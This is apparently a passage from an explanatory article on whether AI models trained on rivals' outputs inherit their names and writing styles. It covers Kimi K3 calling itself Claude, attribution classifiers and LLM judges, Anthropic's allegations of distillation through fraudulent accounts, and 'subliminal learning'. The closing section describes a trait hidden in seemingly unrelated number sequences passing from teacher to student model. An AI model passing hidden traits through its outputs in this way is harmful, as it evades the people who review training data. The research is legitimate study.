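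On 20 July, three days after their first test, the researchers asked K3 again through the same service. It named itself correctly all ten times they asked directly, and none of 40 answers across four versions of the test mentioned Claude. If K3 still called itself Claude 40% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be only about 0.6%. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. Moonshot was already blocking some politically sensitive questions before they reached the model, so it had a way to intervene without retraining K3. Running the published weights on another computer would show whether the model itself still makes the mistake.

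### What a wrong name can show about training

If a model gives another model's name as its own, that is weak evidence of distillation, which means deliberately collecting a rival model's answers to train on. OLMo called itself GPT in 45.5% of its answers after extra training on text written entirely by people. Its pretraining text probably included some of ChatGPT's output, picked up with other text from the web.

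A correct name is also weak evidence that no distillation took place. The names Nemotron gave for itself barely changed when researchers trained it on other models' answers, and K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days. Developers have good reason to correct a wrong name quickly. When Li and colleagues asked people to imagine that a model had given the wrong name for itself, the number of tasks they would use it for fell by 36%, compared with 14% for an arithmetic mistake.

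If a model gives the same wrong name in many languages and wordings, through its developer's own service, it probably learned that name in training. A single screenshot is weaker evidence. The case for distillation is stronger if comparable models from the same period don't make the same mistake, since they will have been trained on much of the same web text. The Kimi K2 models fit this description better than Opus 4.8 does. Even then, the name can't show how much a developer took from a rival or whether it did so deliberately. Stronger evidence would have to come from the model's other behaviour or from records of its training.

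A model may also give another model's name without taking the same positions. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, Qwen3.5-397B often said it was Claude, but when asked about Taiwan, it still called it an inalienable part of China in all five answers. Sonnet 4 never took that position and described Taiwan's status as contested.

### Knowing a name and recognising a text

A model's answer to "who are you?" also reveals little about whether it can recognise its own writing. Most of the models in *Know Thyself?* gave the right family name but failed to recognise their own texts. A developer can teach a model its name with examples or supply the name in hidden instructions. Spark, for instance, learned to answer questions about its identity with a fixed introduction, which contains no information about how Spark writes.

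The reverse is also possible. Suppose a Kimi model identifies itself as Claude but can pick out its own texts perfectly. It would correctly answer "yes" when asked whether it wrote one of them, but "Claude" when asked which model did, so it would score zero on a test that used only the second question.

For the same reason, changing a model's name should have little effect on its self-recognition. If Moonshot corrected K3's name by adding an instruction on its servers, K3 presumably wrote much the same way on 20 July as on 17 July. It would have been no better at recognizing its own prose, even though it now gave the right name every time.

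## Do models trained on another model's outputs write like it?

They usually do, at least when researchers know which model the student learned from. In October 2026, researchers tested six students with a classifier that had to choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini. It attributed most of each student's texts to the family of the model that student had learned from. It is much harder to tell from a resemblance whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Kimi K3 and several other models from 2026 write like Claude or GPT in some settings, but outsiders can't inspect their training data, and training on Claude's or GPT's outputs is only one possible cause.

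### How a teacher's habits reach the student

Distillation between companies usually starts with a collection of requests and the teacher model's answers to them. Training then adjusts the student model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The answers don't include the teacher's probabilities, but the tokens in thousands of answers are enough to approximate them.

A model gives every possible token a score before it converts the scores into probabilities. If q_v is the teacher's probability for token v and p_v is the student's, training pushes the student's score for v, on average, in proportion to:

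q_v − p_v

Suppose that the student has reached the end of a bulleted list. These probabilities are invented:

| Next step | Teacher | Student | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "Overall" | 50% | 2% | +0.48 |
| End the answer | 30% | 80% | −0.50 |
| Anything else | 20% | 18% | +0.02 |

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs learns to predict the teacher's next token at each position. Headings, line breaks and the end of an answer are tokens too, so the student can learn to add a closing paragraph or write longer answers in the same way that it learns a favourite word. On average, the training updates shrink to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Because the student uses the same weights for every subject, a habit it learns from questions about cooking can turn up in its answers about law.

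The teacher's name is much easier to remove than these habits. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, and 20 of them mention Claude. A text search will find those 20, and the developer can either replace "Claude" with its own model's name or delete the answers, which still leaves 294,000 tokens in Claude's style. No search can find the style, because it consists of small differences in probability at thousands of positions. To remove it, the developer would have to rewrite every answer, as the researchers did with "caveman" English in the experiment on model names.

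### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues measured how quickly models trained on ChatGPT's outputs begin to write like it. They collected about 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers that other people had made public, and trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's early base model, on ChatGPT's side of them. They then compared the trained models' answers to new requests with ChatGPT's.

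The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request. Their score is roughly the best an imitator could get.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
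| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the student used lists almost exactly as ChatGPT did and had closed about three-quarters of the gap in word overlap. Most of the change in vocabulary came from the first 20 million tokens. The students also learned to decline offensive requests as ChatGPT did, which made their output less toxic.

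The models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style but did not match its factual accuracy. On a test of factual questions, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the general conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. One student model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Paid raters with no special expertise still judged about 70% of the best student model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

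Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a much smaller set of imitation data can't supply the knowledge it lacks. Repetition probably matters too, because almost every answer in the data shows how ChatGPT opens, arranges and closes a reply, while a particular fact may appear only once. When the researchers trained the larger model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers instead, its score on the factual test rose to 27.

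These measurements can't show how much of the new style was specific to ChatGPT, because the study didn't compare the students' answers with those of a second assistant. LLaMA was a base model that often failed to follow instructions, so training on any assistant's answers would probably have given it more lists and a more confident tone.

### Six students with known teachers

That comparison needs several possible teachers, and *Who's Behind the Text?* provides one with a classifier called ATLAS. Its developers started with a small Qwen model and trained three sets of extra weights for it, one on text by GPT, one on text by Claude and one on text by Gemini. Each set makes the Qwen model better at predicting that family's writing. For a new text, ATLAS computes:

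score for a family = average log-probability with that family's weights − average log-probability without them

A positive score means that the family's weights make the text easier to predict. Some sets of weights might improve predictions for AI text in general, so the researchers also scored 3,994 texts by Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families. They adjusted each score by subtracting the average of those texts' scores and dividing by their standard deviation. ATLAS assigns each text to the family with the highest adjusted score.

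The researchers tested this on six public student models whose makers had named the teacher. Each student wrote one text for each of 1,997 prompts, on material such as news, encyclopedia articles and product reviews. The table also includes two models with no reported distillation from the three families. The rejection rate is the share of texts that none of the three sets of weights made easier to predict.

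| Model | Teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | **93.6%** | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | **87.3%** | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | **92.9%** | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | **76.4%** | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | **76.0%** | 0.6% |
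| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | **63.3%** | 1.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | None reported | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite-3.0-8B | None reported | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

ATLAS assigned the largest share of each student's texts to the right teacher for all six students. Random guessing among three families would get all six right about once in 729 tries. The best evidence comes from the two students that shared a base model, Qwen3-8B. ATLAS assigned 93.6% of the first student's texts to GPT and 63.3% of the second's to Gemini. The base model can't explain that difference, so the training that followed must have caused it.

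However, ATLAS assigned nearly a third of the second Qwen3-8B student's texts to GPT, even though the student's teacher was Gemini. The researchers didn't report results for Qwen3-8B before either round of training, so the GPT share might come from Qwen's own style or from classifier mistakes.

ATLAS has to assign every text to one of the three families, including the texts it rejects, so it would produce a percentage for each family whoever the author was. The two comparison models, Falcon and Granite, had fairly even percentages and high rejection rates, which suggests that neither writes much like any of the three. However, a high rejection rate doesn't rule out a known teacher, since ATLAS rejected 30.2% of the texts by the student that learned from GPT-5.

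### Models with undisclosed training

The researchers also applied ATLAS to 12 released models without assuming that any of them had learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Some results were as one-sided as those for the known students. ATLAS assigned to Claude 93.8% of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% of those by Kimi K2.6 and 84.7% of those by GLM-5.2. It assigned to GPT 92.2% of texts by Grok 4.7 and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ATLAS rejected at most 1.5% of each model's texts.

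Those rates are lower than most of the rates for models with known teachers, so they aren't evidence of distillation. They may only show that current assistants write more like one another than like Falcon and Granite, two small models from 2024. ATLAS also assigned 59% to 73% of the texts by each of four Korean models to GPT, but GPT's style may simply be the most common among assistants.

Resemblance to Claude has a similar problem. The researchers trained ATLAS on the oldest version of each model family in their collection and also tested it on newer ones. When this test covered five families and familiar kinds of text, ATLAS misclassified 32.5% of the newer Gemini texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT texts as Claude's. Newer models from different companies may therefore share habits that ATLAS treats as signs of Claude. Such shared habits can't fully explain the results for Kimi and GLM,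 because ATLAS didn't attribute every new model's text to Claude.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in November 2026 by asking language models who had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each credited at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. The judges credited most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to GPT.

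The two studies agree on Grok 4.7 and MiniMax M3, which appear in both. ATLAS assigned nearly all of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT. It assigned 56.4% of MiniMax M3's texts to GPT and 43.6% to Claude. The agreement is useful because ATLAS compares probabilities and doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of which companies are famous.

### Inherited style or a familiar name?

A judge that doesn't recognise a model may answer "Claude" because it has to answer something. This is a serious possibility for Kimi K3, which came out after Fable 5.2's training data ended. Earlier Kimi models let us test this. The table shows how often each judge correctly named Moonshot.

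| Writer | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93.3% | 50.7% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77.3% | 29.3% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5.2 could evidently recognize Kimi's writing. If K3 had kept that style, Fable 5.2 should still have attributed many of K3's texts to Moonshot, just as it attributed texts to Anthropic when they came from Claude models released too late to be described in its training data. The drop from 77.3% to zero is good evidence that Kimi's style changed between the two releases, but it doesn't show that the new style came from Claude.

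Desai and colleagues looked at the features the judges cited. When the judges credited a text by an open-weight model to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests that they were defaulting to a name they knew. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the exceptions. In their texts, all three judges noticed the dry wit that they also found in Claude's. Opus 5.5 cited endings that return to the opening and articles that close on a quotation, and Argon cited spaces around dashes and asides in brackets. The judges found these traits much less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

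The results for Kimi K2 make it less likely that the judges chose Claude first and looked for its traits afterwards. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of K2's texts to Claude and Argon attributed 93%, but both found far fewer of Claude's traits in them than in K3's texts. Choosing Claude was therefore not enough to make them list its traits.

The researchers also ran a stylometric analysis, which uses software to measure features of style and doesn't need a judge to name an author. It showed the same shifts, even after they removed the dense style that recent models share. So the shifts don't depend on a judge's habit of choosing familiar names or on that shared style.

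The same methods link the other group to GPT. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits, and almost none of Claude's, in texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two MiniMax models.

Fable 5.2 attributed most of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, while ATLAS assigned most of them to Claude. These results may be compatible, because ATLAS could only choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini. K2.6 may have resembled Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still had a style of its own that Fable 5.2 could recognise.

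The evidence that K3 writes like Claude in stories, news and op-eds is fairly strong, but the cause is less certain. Moonshot might have trained K3 on Claude's answers, but K3 could also have picked up Claude's habits from web pages that people wrote with Claude's help. Two companies that reward the same qualities in an essay might also arrive at similar habits independently. Desai and colleagues say only that the errors are consistent with reports of distillation.

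### Kimi K3 without Claude's favourite phrases

The researchers who asked Kimi K3 for its name in July 2026 also counted phrases in its replies, and those results suggest the opposite. They gave several models short conversational scenarios in which a user asked the assistant a direct question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often began by promising honesty, with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you". The researchers counted such openings and three other features, first without assigning an identity and then with the instruction "You are Claude".

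| Share of replies with the feature | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 as Claude | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 as Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of honesty | 88% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 48% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 61% |
| Em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 92% | 54% | 93% |

K3 promised honesty about one-eighth as often as Sonnet 4.6 and used em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2. It came somewhat closer than GPT-5.2 to Sonnet's rates of promising honesty and using "genuinely." An instruction calling it Claude changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that any Claude text in K3's training had blended into its usual assistant voice and hadn't given it a separate Claude persona. This test was not very strong, because K3 accepted the name Claude only half the time under the instruction.

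GLM-5.2, by contrast, used all four features much more often when told that it was Claude, and it overdid two of them. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its replies and used em dashes in 93%, compared with 1% and 0% for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. A model could learn one from people's descriptions and parodies of Claude, as well as from Claude's own answers.

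These results don't directly contradict those of Desai and colleagues, because the texts were different. A story or an op-ed can have recurring motifs and a carefully prepared ending, while a short reply mostly shows how the assistant addresses people. A developer could train its model to use a particular conversational voice without changing its habits in longer writing. Ryan Greenblatt's tests of K3 also suggest a mixture. He found that its statements about values sounded like Claude's, but its written reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models.

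The measures also differ. A count of "with you" doesn't measure dry wit, which a judge may notice without caring how a reply begins. Even the results for dashes may not conflict. Argon noticed the spaces around K3's dashes, while the other researchers counted replies that contained an em dash, and shorter dashes can have spaces around them too.

Sonnet 4.6 may also have been the wrong Claude model for the comparison. If K3 learned from an older version, it should have copied that version's favourite phrases, which may differ from Sonnet 4.6's. The researchers chose the four features by hand for these scenarios and describe the analysis as exploratory. The phrase counts therefore don't prove that K3 didn't learn from Claude, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that K3 writes like Claude in every setting.

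### What Anthropic alleged

The strongest claims about distillation rest on evidence other than writing style. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it alleges that the companies got access through resellers.

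| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to their requests and the infrastructure they used, and that other firms confirmed some of its findings. In one case, it says the data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Such records could be much better evidence than similar style, but Anthropic describes them without publishing them. It also competes with all three companies and uses the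 accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

Desai and colleagues report that Anthropic later accused Zhipu and Alibaba too, and that the US National Security Agency and other bodies said in an advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax had distilled GPT-5. They also cite Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

The writing matches some of these claims better than others. The judges linked Moonshot's and Zhipu's latest models to Claude, and those of xAI, Alibaba and MiniMax to GPT. Anthropic says MiniMax collected far more from Claude than Moonshot did, yet the judges found almost none of Claude's traits in MiniMax M3. ATLAS assigned nearly all the texts by the earlier MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, so MiniMax's style may have changed between releases. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's writing resembled GPT's.

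The alleged targets could explain some of the mismatches. A model trained on Claude's computer code might pick up few of its habits in fiction. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A model trained that way might never be trained on text that Claude wrote. Its style could instead move towards what Claude rates highly, which may differ from how Claude writes.

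### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Everything so far concerns habits that a reader or a classifier could find in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also inherit a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student started from different base models.

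A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that the student has the original weights and that the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change, Δ. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by:

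ηJᵀJΔ

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, one multiplies it by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights, and some of those weights also affect what the student says about owls. If the two models start from different weights, the same change in output can require quite different changes inside each model, and the argument no longer holds.

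This makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude, unless the two share a base model, which nobody has shown. The earlier experiment on model names also worked between unrelated models, mostly through visible style. However, the owl experiment suggests that within one family, a model's output can carry a trace specific to that model, even when a human reader sees only numbers. The trace affected the student by changing its weights during training. Cloud and colleagues did not test whether a model could detect the trace just by reading the numbers, which self-recognition would require.
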